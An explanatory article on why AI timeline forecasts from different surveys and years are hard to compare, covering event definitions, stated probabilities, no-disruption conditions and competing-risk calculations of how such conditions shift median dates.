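# Why AI timeline forecasts from different years are hard to compare, and how their conditions change the dates

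## What does a forecast date for advanced AI state?

An AI timeline forecast is an estimate of when machines will reach a defined level of ability. Survey teams, forecasting platforms and individual researchers have produced such forecasts for more than fifteen years, and most readers see them as a single year in a headline. That is usually the year by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that machines will have reached that level.

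In October 2023, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues calculated from the answers a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. They calculated a 50% chance of the same for every occupation by 2116. The 69-year gap seems contradictory, because jobs more or less consist of tasks, and a machine that beats people at all tasks should have little trouble with all jobs.

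A date like 2047 is complete only when it comes with the event, the probability, the assumption behind the answer, who answered, and when they answered. In the first forecast, 1,714 researchers surveyed between 5 and 24 October 2023 gave, on average, a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2047, provided that nothing badly disrupts science. The second forecast also gives a 50% chance and comes from 774 respondents to the same survey in the same weeks, but it concerns occupations, and these researchers were not told to set disruption aside. The event and the assumption both differ, and Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what explains the gap.

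Experts also leave out parts of a forecast when they quote its year. Convergence Analysis, a research group that compiled timeline forecasts in 2024, gives the 2047 date with its definition and probability but omits the condition about disruption.

The probability attached to a forecast date is easy to overlook because it is nearly always 50%. The same researchers gave the all-tasks event a 50% chance by 2047 and a 10% chance by 2027, so someone who wanted an alarming headline could have reported the earlier date. They gave the all-occupations event a 10% chance by 2037, only ten years later than the all-tasks event at the same probability.

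### From a curve to a year

Each of these years comes from a curve that gives the probability that the event will have happened by any given future year. Statisticians call this curve a cumulative distribution function, or CDF. It can rise or stay level but never fall, and it reaches 50% in the median year. Grace and colleagues had three points for each respondent, each pairing a year with a probability. They fitted a smooth curve to each person's points and averaged the curves, and the average reached 50% in 2047.

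The hazard rate expresses the same forecast year by year. It is the chance that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened already. Suppose a forecaster at the end of 2026 puts the hazard rate at 10% for 2027, 20% for each of 2028 and 2029, and 10% for every year after that.

| Year | Hazard rate | Chance that the event happens in this year | Chance that it has happened by year's end (CDF) |
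|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 2028 | 20% | 18.0% | 28.0% |
| 2029 | 20% | 14.4% | 42.4% |
| 2030 | 10% | 5.8% | 48.2% |
| 2031 | 10% | 5.2% | 53.3% |

The 18% for 2028 is 20% of the 90% of cases in which the event did not happen in 2027. In general, with hazard rates h₁, h₂, … hₙ, the chance that the event has happened by the end of year n is 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₙ).

When does this forecaster expect the event? The most likely single year, which statisticians call the mode, is 2028. The median year is 2031. The mean, an average of all possible arrival years weighted by their chances, is 2034, because a long tail of late arrivals pulls it back. All of these are correct summaries of one unchanged opinion. (If the forecaster also thought that the event might never happen, there would be no finite mean at all, while the median would survive as long as the total chance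 stayed above 50%.)

Newspapers have confused these numbers. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI automates its own development during 2027. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had a median of 2027 when he began writing and 2028 by the time of publication, but the group kept the earlier date in the story. In episode *50* of the interview podcast AXRP (2026), his co-author Eli Lifland described 2027 as at or close to the year that team members thought most likely. Their medians were later. *Introducing AI 2027*, a launch post by another co-author on Astral Codex Ten, put the medians of those other than Kokotajlo in the late 2020s or early 2030s. It suggested reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed.

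In January 2026 several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his prediction. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) objected that the articles had compared an old mode with new figures of a different kind. Some of the new figures came from running the group's computer model once with every input at its median value, which can give a noticeably different year from the median of many runs. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to the start of 2035. The newspapers were right that the forecast had moved later, but subtracting 2027, the old mode, from Kokotajlo's new median overstates the change by a year.

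### HLMI, FAOL and AGI

In the AI Impacts surveys, the all-tasks event is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The all-occupations event is full automation of labor (FAOL), which arrives when people could build machines to do the work of any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. In both cases, respondents ignore anything for which being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury. Other surveys use HLMI for different events, so readers need each survey's definition to know what its respondents were predicting.

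The problem is worse with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which forecasters define differently. The AI Futures Project uses the term for Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) use a less demanding definition in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND. They define AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level.

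The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of experts and practised forecasters who answer repeated surveys, uses the most exact of the current definitions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) specifies a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. Running it may cost up to five times as much as the equivalent human labour. A system that cost four times as much as a person could therefore count as AGI for LEAP but not as HLMI, which has to be cheaper than people and includes physical work.

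LEAP's panelists forecast when more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists, rather than when it would arrive. An earlier tournament by the same institute asked about the statement "Nick Bostrom believes that AGI exists", which makes one philosopher the judge. Both methods provide a clear way to settle the question, but a machine might meet the definition some time before the judges accept that it has.

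A poll of 103 AI researchers that the news outlet Cybernews ran in October 2026 shows how broadly a loose definition of AGI can be applied. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that the poll described AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it trained on. Of the respondents, 22.3% said that AGI already existed. Five months earlier, the median LEAP expert had named 2050, assuming that AGI would come before 2100. The poll is small and its exact percentage deserves little weight, but its answers and LEAP's are not comparable just because both surveys use the term "AGI".

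Some forecasts barely specify the event they predict. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the AI company Anthropic some credit for naming a date but criticizes the prediction as imprecise. The article had to supply a working definition of "powerful AI" before estimating the prediction's probability at about 6%.

### Possible, built, in use

A definition also has to specify which stage of development or adoption the date refers to. A machine that can do a surgeon's work might become possible several years before anyone builds it, and most hospitals might take decades longer to buy it.

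The AI Impacts questions concern the earliest of these moments. Both definitions include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." For a set of narrower tasks in the same survey, Grace and colleagues defined a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to. LEAP's question concerns a later moment, when somebody has built the system and put it on sale. Wide use comes later still. Convergence Analysis prefers to forecast "transformative AI", meaning AI capable of changing society as much as the industrial revolution did, and stresses that building such a system in a laboratory would transform nothing until people adopted it.

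Respondents may not all have followed the instruction. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in the preprint of the survey paper, suspected that some had taken full automation of labor to require adoption, contrary to the question's wording. Convergence Analysis suspects the same and blames the word "automation", which suggests machines that are doing the work, not just able to do it. Even Sarma and colleagues, who distinguish technical capability from operational deployment and societal transformation, describe the 2116 estimate as requiring economic deployment, which the question's wording does not.

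Forecasters who worry about losing control of AI have further stages in mind. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* lists several things that people may mean by a timeline, including the moment when AI has taken over AI research, the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome, and the death of everyone. Two people who both say "2027" may disagree by years if one means AI taking over AI research and the other means everyone's death.

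### The assumption, the people and the day

Some assumptions, such as the no-disruption condition, come from the survey team, and others come from the forecasters. In a November 2026 update that Mowshowitz quotes, the members of the AI Futures Project wrote that a Superhuman AI Researcher, meaning an AI that can take over AI research itself, would likely arrive in 2027 "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". Their date therefore does not account for the industry-wide pause that they were calling for.

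LEAP's forecast of 2050 depends on a different kind of assumption, that a majority of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave this an 80% chance. The forecast is therefore for when AGI would come if it came this century. The experts' range was wide, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

Forecasts also differ by who makes them. Different groups answered the Nick Bostrom question with identical wording in one tournament, which makes their answers unusually easy to compare. The median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record on short-range forecasting questions) put the probability by 2050 at 21%, while the median AI expert put it at 46%. Convergence Analysis notes that superforecasters have no track record over such long periods, so we can't use their record to determine which group is right.

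The date a forecast was made can matter as much as its other details. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 in January 2025, 2028 that April and December 2030 in January 2026. In the first quarter of 2026, it moved about a year and a half earlier. Without the date of the forecast, the statement "Kokotajlo expects AGI in 2028" could be accurate one month and wrong the next.

Large surveys have a similar problem because their results can appear long after the respondents answer. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, covers the fourth round of AI Impacts' Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), in which 1,580 researchers gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042. The results came out in September 2026, but the researchers had answered in December 2024, before the release of most of the AI systems that the article's readers would have had in mind.

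### Headline dates from 2012 to 2026

The table gives the five parts for some of the best-known dates. Three rows come from older expert surveys that Convergence Analysis collected. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran one, Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues ran another, and Baobao Zhang and colleagues ran the third. Another row comes from Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts. A dash means the work in the last column quotes the date without an assumption, though the forecasters may have made one.

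| Day of the answers | People | Event | Assumption | Probability and year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | AI experts (Müller and Bostrom) | HLMI, own definition | – | 50% by 2040 | Convergence Analysis |
| 2016 | AI researchers (ESPAI) | HLMI / FAOL | No disruption / none | 50% by 2061 / 2136 | Grace and colleagues |
| 2018 | AI experts (Gruetzemacher) | AI does 99% of paid human tasks | – | 50% by 2068 | Convergence Analysis |
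| 2019 | AI experts (Zhang) | AI does 90% of economically relevant tasks | – | 50% by 2060 | Convergence Analysis |
| June–August 2022 | AI researchers (ESPAI) | HLMI / FAOL | No disruption / none | 50% by 2060 / 2164 | Grace and colleagues |
| October 2023 | AI researchers (ESPAI) | HLMI / FAOL | No disruption / none | 50% by 2047 / 2116 | Grace and colleagues |
| February 2024 | Metaculus users | AGI | – | 50% by 2031 | Convergence Analysis |
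| December 2024 | AI researchers (ESPAI) | HLMI / FAOL | – | 50% by 2042 / 2098 | Portfolio |
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo / Lifland | AGI, meaning TED-AI | – | 50% by 2028 / 2031 | AI Futures Project |
| April–May 2026 | LEAP experts / superforecasters | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | It happens before 2100 | 50% by 2050 / 2047 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| November 2026 | AI Futures Project members | Superhuman AI Researcher | No substantial deliberate slowdown | "Likely" in 2027 | thezvi |

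## What have forecasters been told to assume?

Some early pollsters of AI researchers didn't tell them to assume anything. In about 1972 Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer, asked 67 computer scientists how long it would take to reach "computing exhibiting intelligence at adult human level". At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, the organisers asked for the earliest date at which machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and 50 of 123 voters chose "never". *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes both polls. Dartmouth voters could have chosen "never" because they expected nuclear war to end computer science or because they thought that machines can't think, and nobody can now tell who had which reason.

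Some surveys ask forecasters to assume that nothing disrupts progress, so that their dates don't reflect the chance of a disaster. In 2011 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom asked 35 people at a conference when human-level machine intelligence would arrive, "assuming no global catastrophe halts progress", and the median year for a 50% chance was 2050. Later questionnaires contain similar clauses, but the wording and the list of disruptions to ignore have changed several times.

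### Kruel's interviews

Alexander Kruel, who wrote as XiXiDu on the blog LessWrong, emailed researchers about risks from AI and published their replies between 2011 and 2013. His early *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI* contains no question about dates. When he added one, he used the same sentence as Sandberg and Bostrom. In a remark underneath, he explained that he meant the probability of human-level AI by a particular year, assuming "no wars ∧ no disasters ∧ beneficially political and economic development" (∧ means "and").

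Respondents who followed the remark had to assume far more than those who followed only the sentence. The sentence still allowed for a regional war, or even a world war that slowed research by a decade without halting it. The remark ruled out every war and disaster, and also required politics and the economy to go well. Read literally, that condition could not be met, because several wars were already under way when Kruel sent his emails. (A probability conditional on something that cannot happen is undefined, because calculating it means dividing by zero.) Respondents must have read "no wars" as "no wars big enough to matter", and Kruel did not tell them how big that was.

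Kruel later dropped the remark. His final questions, reproduced in *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020), asked people to assume "beneficial political and economic development and that no global catastrophe halts progress". On paper, at least, the condition became weaker. It looks stronger if only the question sentences are compared, because favourable politics and economics now appear in them, but early respondents already had that assumption from the remark. The remark also told them to assume no wars or disasters, an instruction that later respondents never saw.

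Kruel also changed the event he asked about. LessWrong readers had complained that respondents were quarrelling with the phrase "human-level", so he asked instead about AI roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. Early and late answers could therefore differ because of the condition, the event or the people chosen. William Uther, a computer scientist, received both versions and might have helped to separate these causes, but he didn't give a year in response to either.

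Nine of the researchers who did give years at all three probabilities were:

| Interviewee | Version of the question | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | Early | 2018 | 2028 | 2050 |
| Nils Nilsson | Early, with his own definition | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 |
| Richard Loosemore | Later | 2015 | 2020 | 2025 |
| Monica Anderson | Later | 2020 | 2026 | 2034 |
| Pei Wang | Later | 2020 | 2030 | 2050 |
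| J. Storrs Hall | Later | 2020 | 2030 | 2040 |
| Eray Ozkural | Later | 2025 | 2030 | 2045 |
| Laurent Orseau | Later | 2017 | 2032 | 2100 |
| Kevin Korb | Later | 2050 | 2200 | 2500 |

Nilsson, a founder of AI research, defined human-level AI as a machine that can do around 80% of human jobs at least as well as people.

Korb, who taught machine learning at Monash University, gave by far the latest dates in the table. He answered as if there would be no disruptions, but added: "The assumptions, by the way, are unrealistic. There will be disruptions." His date for the world he actually expected would presumably have been later than 2200, but Kruel didn't ask for one.

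Hector Levesque, who works on how machines represent knowledge, objected for a different reason from Korb. He refused to give a date because there were "a lot of factors beyond wars etc", so the question remained hard for him even with war set aside.

Paul Cohen of the University of Arizona gave no year either. Later in the same interview, he predicted that people were much more likely to destroy their universities and research base, and to fight over land and water, than to be wiped out by AI. If the anti-intellectual politics of the time continued, he wrote, it would first destroy the research that could produce intelligent machines. That prediction bears on AI timelines, but Kruel had told him to leave such disruption out of his answer about timelines, so he raised it in his answer about human extinction.

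On 31 December 2011, Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, posted a forecast in which 2025 was the most likely year and 2028 the mean, provided that "nothing crazy happens like a nuclear war". That condition is much looser than Kruel's "no wars" and "no disasters". Since then, a pandemic has killed millions of people and a full-scale war has broken out in Ukraine. Those events break Kruel's condition, which would mean Legg's forecast can no longer be right or wrong, but they don't break Legg's own. It would be odd to apply Kruel's condition to Legg's forecast when Legg had stated a different one.

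### Müller and Bostrom's survey

Between November 2012 and May 2013, Müller and Bostrom sent a short online questionnaire to four groups: participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants in two Oxford conferences on AGI, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most cited living authors in AI. They received 170 responses to 549 invitations. The response rate was 65% for the AGI conferences and 10% for the Greek association. A person who belonged to two groups counted once in each, so somewhat fewer than 170 people responded.

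Some people refused on principle to answer the questionnaire. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, called it biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom wrote again to 28 people who had not replied, to find out whether they expected later dates than those who had. Three answered, and their answers did not suggest later dates, but three are too few to tell.

The questionnaire defined HLMI as a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a ...". It asked respondents to assume "that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption" and to choose the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% probability that such a machine would exist. They could pick any year up to 5000 or tick "never".

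The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. For the 50% question, the median was 2040 among the AGI conference attendees, 2048 in the philosophy and theory group, and 2050 in the other two groups. The mean was 2081, because a few respondents chose very distant years.

Seven respondents ticked "never" for the 50% date, and 28 did so for the 90% date. Müller and Bostrom left these answers out of the averages, which makes the 2075 figure look more settled than it was. But the condition makes a "never" easier to interpret than it was at Dartmouth, because someone who had read it should not have been thinking of nuclear war when they ticked the box.

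Respondents were asked to ignore more events under the new clause than under Sandberg and Bostrom's. The 2011 respondents could set aside a catastrophe only if it halted progress, whereas the new clause also covers major disruptions that only slow science, for example to half speed. Unlike Kruel's wording, the new clause contains nothing about politics or the economy, so a respondent who expected mediocre government and a couple of recessions could leave them in the forecast.

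The condition also applies only to the question of when HLMI will arrive. Müller and Bostrom then asked how soon after HLMI a machine would greatly surpass every human in most professions, and the median respondent gave this a 10% chance within two years and a 75% chance within thirty. For that question, respondents had to assume only that HLMI would exist at some point. They therefore had to rule out a world war in 2060 when they dated HLMI, but not when they estimated how long the next step would take. Adding thirty years to the HLMI date combines answers given under different assumptions.

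Müller and Bostrom explain several of their choices. They coined a new term because "human-level intelligence" provokes resistance, kept the questionnaire short to raise the response rate, and asked first about research methods so that people would think about what HLMI requires before estimating when it would arrive. They give no reason for the condition, but they may have carried it over from earlier work. They wanted answers that they could compare with earlier polls, and Sandberg, who had used a similar clause the year before, helped with the wording.

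Such a clause makes sense, even if nobody wrote down why. AI researchers know more than most people about whether a research problem will be solved within twenty years, but probably no more than most about whether there will be a war. The condition lets them forecast the research without also having to guess about war. But the resulting date applies only if the condition holds, so it is no longer a forecast of what will happen.

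### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts attached the same condition about "human scientific activity" to its HLMI question. Its HLMI has to do every task better and more cheaply than people, while Müller and Bostrom's has to match a typical person in most professions. Respondents to the 2016 ESPAI gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2061, compared with 2040 in the older survey. The condition is one of the few things the two surveys share, so it cannot explain the 21-year difference between their forecasts.

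The full-automation question has no such instruction. Respondents who read both questions literally therefore had to ignore the possibility of a world war when estimating when machines could do every task, but allow for it when estimating when machines could do every job. How much of the 69-year gap in the 2023 results this could explain depends on how likely they thought such disruptions were.

The survey defines its narrower tasks as feasible when a top laboratory could do them within a year if it chose to. This definition partly acts as a condition, since a laboratory that could do a task but prefers to work on something else does not delay the date. But it covers only the last year of work, not the research that makes that year possible. If every leading laboratory stopped training larger models for ten years, they might all still be unable to do the task within a year when the pause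 ended, and the date would be later.

The instruction attached to HLMI and full automation, "Think feasibility, not adoption", has a similar effect. A law that forbids hospitals to use a robot surgeon doesn't change the date, because the robot is still possible, but a law against training the robot's software may change it.

### As fast as technically feasible

The AI Futures Project recently added a different kind of condition to its forecasts. In April 2026 the group moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder to mid-2028. That milestone is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The announcement included no condition about speed beside the new median, so a reader could take it as a forecast of what would really happen. By August 2026 the group's forecasts were conditional on progress as fast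 as technically feasible. The condition seems to have been added to the headline dates between April and August, so dates from those two months are not directly comparable.

Assuming that AI will progress as fast as is technically feasible is a very strong assumption. AI companies spend time on safety tests, wait for planning permission, run short of money and argue with regulators. These non-technical limits slow progress even in a normal year. A date forecast under this condition is best read as the earliest that the forecasters think plausible at a given probability, and the real date will be later if anything gets in the way.

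It is also stronger than the condition in the AI Futures Project update that Mowshowitz quotes, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". That forecast still allows for ordinary delays, wars and market crashes, because none of these is a deliberate attempt to slow AI down. The survey designers, by contrast, told people to ignore disasters and left unclear whether to ignore deliberate restraint too. Both dates are conditional, but on different things, so subtracting one from the other would make no sense.

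Metaculus asks its users when developers will announce the first general AI system and does not tell them to ignore any scenario. Someone who sees a fair chance of a world war in the 2030s, or of an international ban on AI, has to move some probability to later years, and someone who expects a government crash programme has to move some to earlier years.

### What each wording leaves out

In the table, "out" means the forecaster should ignore the event, "in" means the forecaster should allow for it, and "unclear" means the wording supports either reading. The table covers severe wars, pandemics and depressions, and regulation that slows development.

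| Wording | War | Pandemic | Depression | Collapse of AI funding | Regulation | Voluntary pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No global catastrophe halts progress" (Sandberg and Bostrom; Kruel's early sentence alone) | Out if it halts progress | Out if it halts progress | Unclear | In | In | In |
| Kruel's early remark | Out | Out | Out | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Kruel's later question | Out | Out if it halts progress | Out | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
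| No "major negative disruption" (Müller and Bostrom; ESPAI on HLMI) | Out | Out | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| ESPAI's definition of a feasible task | In | In | In | In | Unclear | Out for the last year of work only |
| As fast as technically feasible (AI Futures Project) | Unclear | Unclear | Out | Out | Out | Out |
| No "substantial deliberate slowdown" (AI Futures Project) | In | In | In | In | Out if substantial and deliberate | Out if substantial |
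| No condition (ESPAI on full automation; Metaculus) | In | In | In | In | In | In |

Some of the unclear entries probably don't matter much. For example, a war that destroyed chip factories is hard to classify under the AI Futures Project's August condition because it would change what is technically feasible, but few readers will use those forecasts to learn about the effects of war.

Funding matters more, because it has collapsed before. After the critical Lighthill report of 1973, British support for AI research shrank while the rest of British science carried on. This was clearly not a major negative disruption to "human scientific activity" for a physicist, but an AI researcher who had lost a laboratory might have disagreed. The pandemic of 2020 presents the opposite problem, because it closed laboratories all over the world but AI research continued, and OpenAI released GPT-3 during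 it.

The most important gap is that the condition doesn't make clear whether a deliberate slowdown counts as a disruption. If governments agreed to stop all large training runs for ten years, one could argue that this was a major negative disruption, since it would interrupt the research that leads to HLMI, perhaps for longer than a war would. But biologists, chemists and most computer scientists would go on working, so human scientific activity would continue. The word "negative" is also unclear, because people who want a pause think it would do good. And "disruption" suggests something that happens to science from outside, like an earthquake, more than a policy that scientists might ask for themselves.

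On balance, the wording fits war and disaster better than a pause, so a careful respondent should probably have allowed for a pause in the forecast. Probably few were that careful. Two respondents could agree about the technology and the chance of a pause and still give different years, and nothing in the survey would show why.

Kruel's phrase "beneficial political and economic development" has the same defect, and it is more serious here because his interviews were about the dangers of AI. A respondent who feared AI might well count a treaty to slow it down as beneficial political development, while one who didn't would see the treaty as an obstacle that Kruel had asked everyone to assume wouldn't exist.

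The ambiguity has also grown with time, although the wording has not changed. Müller and Bostrom's respondents in 2012 had little reason to wonder about a pause. The ESPAI respondents of October 2023 answered about seven months after the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published an open letter calling for a six-month halt to the largest training runs. If some of them had that letter in mind when they read "disruption", they were setting aside a possibility that the 2012 respondents would hardly have considered. Fixed wording usually makes surveys comparable, but it does not remove this difference.

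### How the condition gets lost

Müller and Bostrom's own abstract left out the condition before journalists did. It gives a one in two chance that developers will build HLMI around 2040 to 2050, but does not mention that respondents were assuming no disruption, so a reporter who read only the abstract could not know about the condition. The paper's conclusion leaves it out too, and describes HLMI as AI that reaches "overall human ability" rather than as a machine that can do most professions.

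Other sources then repeat the omission. Convergence Analysis lists the 2040 date without an assumption, and Portfolio's article for Hungarian readers on the latest ESPAI round does the same with 2042. These sources report the year correctly, but leaving out the condition changes "by 2042 if nothing badly disrupts science" to "by 2042", which is a bolder forecast.

A paraphrase can mislead more subtly by misdescribing an assumption. AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* (2014) reports that Kruel interviewed 37 people, of whom 20 gave full numerical answers, with medians of 2025, 2035 and 2070 for the three probabilities. It describes the assumption behind these dates as "business as usual", which includes recessions, budget cuts and bad governments. Kruel had asked people to assume beneficial political and economic development, a rather more favourable condition.

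## How does leaving out wars, catastrophes and political obstacles move the date?

Medical statisticians have long dealt with a version of this problem. A patient who dies of cancer can no longer have a heart attack, so anyone estimating the risk of heart attacks must decide how to treat deaths from cancer, which statisticians call a competing risk. In *An Introduction to Competing Risks in Epidemiology*, Sørensen, Horváth-Puhó and Peacock use the example of 156,245 Danish patients who had had a blood clot in a vein. When they treated patients who died of unrelated causes as if they had dropped out of the study, the ten-year risk of a heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular death was 30.7%. When they accounted for the fact that those patients could no longer have any of these events, it was 23.5%.

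A survey that tells AI researchers to assume no disruption asks for a forecast like the 30.7% figure, while the 23.5% figure corresponds to a forecast of what will really happen.

### The formula

Take a disruption that ends AI research for good, such as a nuclear war from which industry never recovers. AI can then arrive at time s only if research reaches its goal at s and no such disruption has happened by s. Write f(s) for the probability density of arrival in a world without disruption, so that f(s) multiplied by a short stretch of time gives the chance of arrival in that stretch. Write S(s) for the probability that no halting disruption has happened by s. If AI progress and disruption are independent, the chance of both is the product of the two, and adding up the products for every moment until t gives the unconditional probability of arrival by t:

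P(t) = ∫₀ᵗ f(s) S(s) ds

The integral is easiest to work out when both hazard rates are constant. With a hazard rate h for AI and d for a permanent halt, f(s) is h·e^(−hs) and S(s) is e^(−ds), and the result is:

P(t) = h/(h + d) × (1 − e^(−(h+d)t))

The fraction h/(h + d) is the chance that AI ever arrives. If the hazard rate is 3% for AI and 1% for a halt, that chance is 75%. The term in brackets is the chance that either AI or a halt has happened by t.

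Suppose a forecaster gives AI a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years if nothing disrupts research. This implies a continuous hazard rate h of ln 2 / 20, or 3.47% a year, which is equivalent to a 3.41% chance in each year that AI has not yet arrived. If disruptions that permanently stop research occur at rate d, the unconditional median is ln(2h/(h − d))/(h + d) years, which exists only when d is smaller than h.

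| Hazard rate of a permanent halt | Chance of AI within 20 years | Median | Chance that AI ever arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 20.0 years | 100% |
| 0.5% | 47.9% | 21.4 years | 87.4% |
| 1% | 45.8% | 23.1 years | 77.6% |
| 2% | 42.2% | 28.4 years | 63.4% |
| 3% | 38.9% | 41.8 years | 53.6% |
| 3.47% | 37.5% | None | 50.0% |
| 4% | 36.0% | None | 46.4% |

The first percentage point of risk adds about three years to the median, and the third adds more than thirteen. At 3.47%, a halt is as likely to come first as AI is, so the probability of AI approaches 50% but never reaches it. Two forecasters who put the risk at 3% and 3.5% nearly agree, yet one has a median about 42 years away and the other has no median. The probabilities they give to AI within 20 years differ by less than two percentage points, which is a much fairer measure of their disagreement.

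The smaller risks change the forecast only slightly. If a disruption that halts AI development has a 1% chance of happening each year, it has an 18% chance of happening within 20 years, but it lowers the chance of AI by then by only about four percentage points. In half of the futures with a disruption, AI would not have arrived within 20 years anyway. In slightly more than half of the rest, AI arrives before the disruption.

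### Why early dates move less than late ones

With the same 1% hazard rate, the other points on the forecaster's curve move by very different amounts.

| Probability of AI | Date without disruption | Date with a 1% hazard rate of a halt |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.0 years | 3.1 years |
| 25% | 8.3 years | 8.7 years |
| 50% | 20.0 years | 23.1 years |
| 75% | 40.0 years | 76.0 years |
| 90% | 66.4 years | Never |

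The 10% date moves by about eighteen days, because there is hardly any time for a war to happen first. The 75% date moves by 36 years, because the risk has accumulated for decades by then and the probability curve is so flat that regaining a few lost percentage points takes many more years. As a rule of thumb, a date moves by the lost probability divided by the slope of the curve.

The constant hazard rate also gives a misleading picture of steepness. It makes the coming year the most likely year for AI to arrive, which few forecasters believe, and it gives a long flat tail. If a second forecaster thinks AI is equally likely to arrive at any time between 10 and 30 years from now, and certain not to arrive outside that period, the undisrupted median is again 20 years. A halting risk of 1%, 2% or 3% a year moves it to 21.7, 24.0 or 27.3 years, whereas the first forecaster's median moves to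 41.8 years at a 3% risk. At a 1% risk, the second forecaster loses more probability by year 20 than the first (the chance of AI falls to 43.1%), because AI can't arrive until there have been at least ten years of halting risk. But the second forecaster's curve is then climbing by about four points a year, compared with 1.4 points for the constant hazard rate, so it soon reaches 50%.

The risk of disruption won't stay constant either, and risk in the near future delays the median most. An 18% chance of a halt tomorrow, with no risk afterwards, would move the first forecaster's median to 27.2 years. A steady risk of 1% a year, which adds up to the same 18% over 20 years, would move it to 23.1 years.

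### Delays and permanent halts

Few of the events that survey designers had in mind would end AI research permanently. Suppose there is a 20% chance that something delays the whole arrival curve by ten years. If F(t) is the probability of arrival by t without disruption, the median is the t that solves 0.8·F(t) + 0.2·F(t − 10) = 0.5. With the constant hazard rate of 3.47%, the median is 22.3 years. A 20% chance of a permanent halt at the start would move it to 28.3 years.

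A thirty-year delay gives the same median as a permanent halt, 28.3 years. In the delayed futures AI can't arrive until year 30, and by then the undelayed futures have already carried the total probability past 50%. Readers therefore can't tell from the median whether a forecaster fears a long delay or the end of civilisation. The two forecasts differ only at later dates. With the thirty-year delay the probability reaches 90% in about year 75, but with a permanent halt it never gets above 80%.

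Disruptions can also be temporary and happen more than once. If each one stops research for ten years, and research then resumes where it left off, the hazard rates from the first table give medians of 21.8 years at 1%, 23.7 at 2%, 25.5 at 3% and 27.4 at 4%. A 4% risk of ten-year stoppages therefore moves the date less than a 2% risk of permanent halts. For correcting a survey date, it is probably more useful to study how long disruptions last than how often they happen.

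Some obstacles would slow research without stopping it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a "Threat of Sabotage", in which AI development stays slow because countries threaten to sabotage their rivals' projects. The threat alone may be enough to keep it slow. If the world had a 1% chance each year of entering such a state, and research then continued at half speed permanently, the median would be 21.2 years.

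### What it means to assume no disruption

All of these calculations treat the survey answer as a forecast for a world where disruption cannot happen, in which the example forecaster's median is 20 years. A respondent could also take the instruction to mean "consider only the futures in which AI arrives before any disruption". The median for those futures is 15.5 years if the hazard rate of a halt is 1% a year.

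The second figure comes from dividing P(t) by h/(h + d), the chance that AI ever arrives. That leaves 1 − e^(−(h+d)t), which reaches 50% at ln 2/(h + d). The date is early because the longer AI takes, the more likely disruption is to happen first, so the futures in which AI arrives first are mostly those in which it arrives quickly. A higher risk of disruption strengthens this effect. At a 3% risk, the median among those futures is 10.7 years, while the unconditional median rises to 41.8 years.

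In medical statistics the removal of a competing risk has a precise meaning. Young, Stensrud and colleagues (2018), in *A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings*, define it as an intervention: the risk of dying from prostate cancer "under elimination of competing events" is the risk if somebody had prevented every other death. *Competing risks*, a set of lecture slides from Aalborg University in Denmark, has a more cheerful example. The chance that a woman would ever marry was 44%, and the slides calculate that it would be 57% in a world where women were immortal. (The names for these figures are a trap. Young and colleagues call the hypothetical kind "net" and the real kind "crude", and the slides have them the other way round.)

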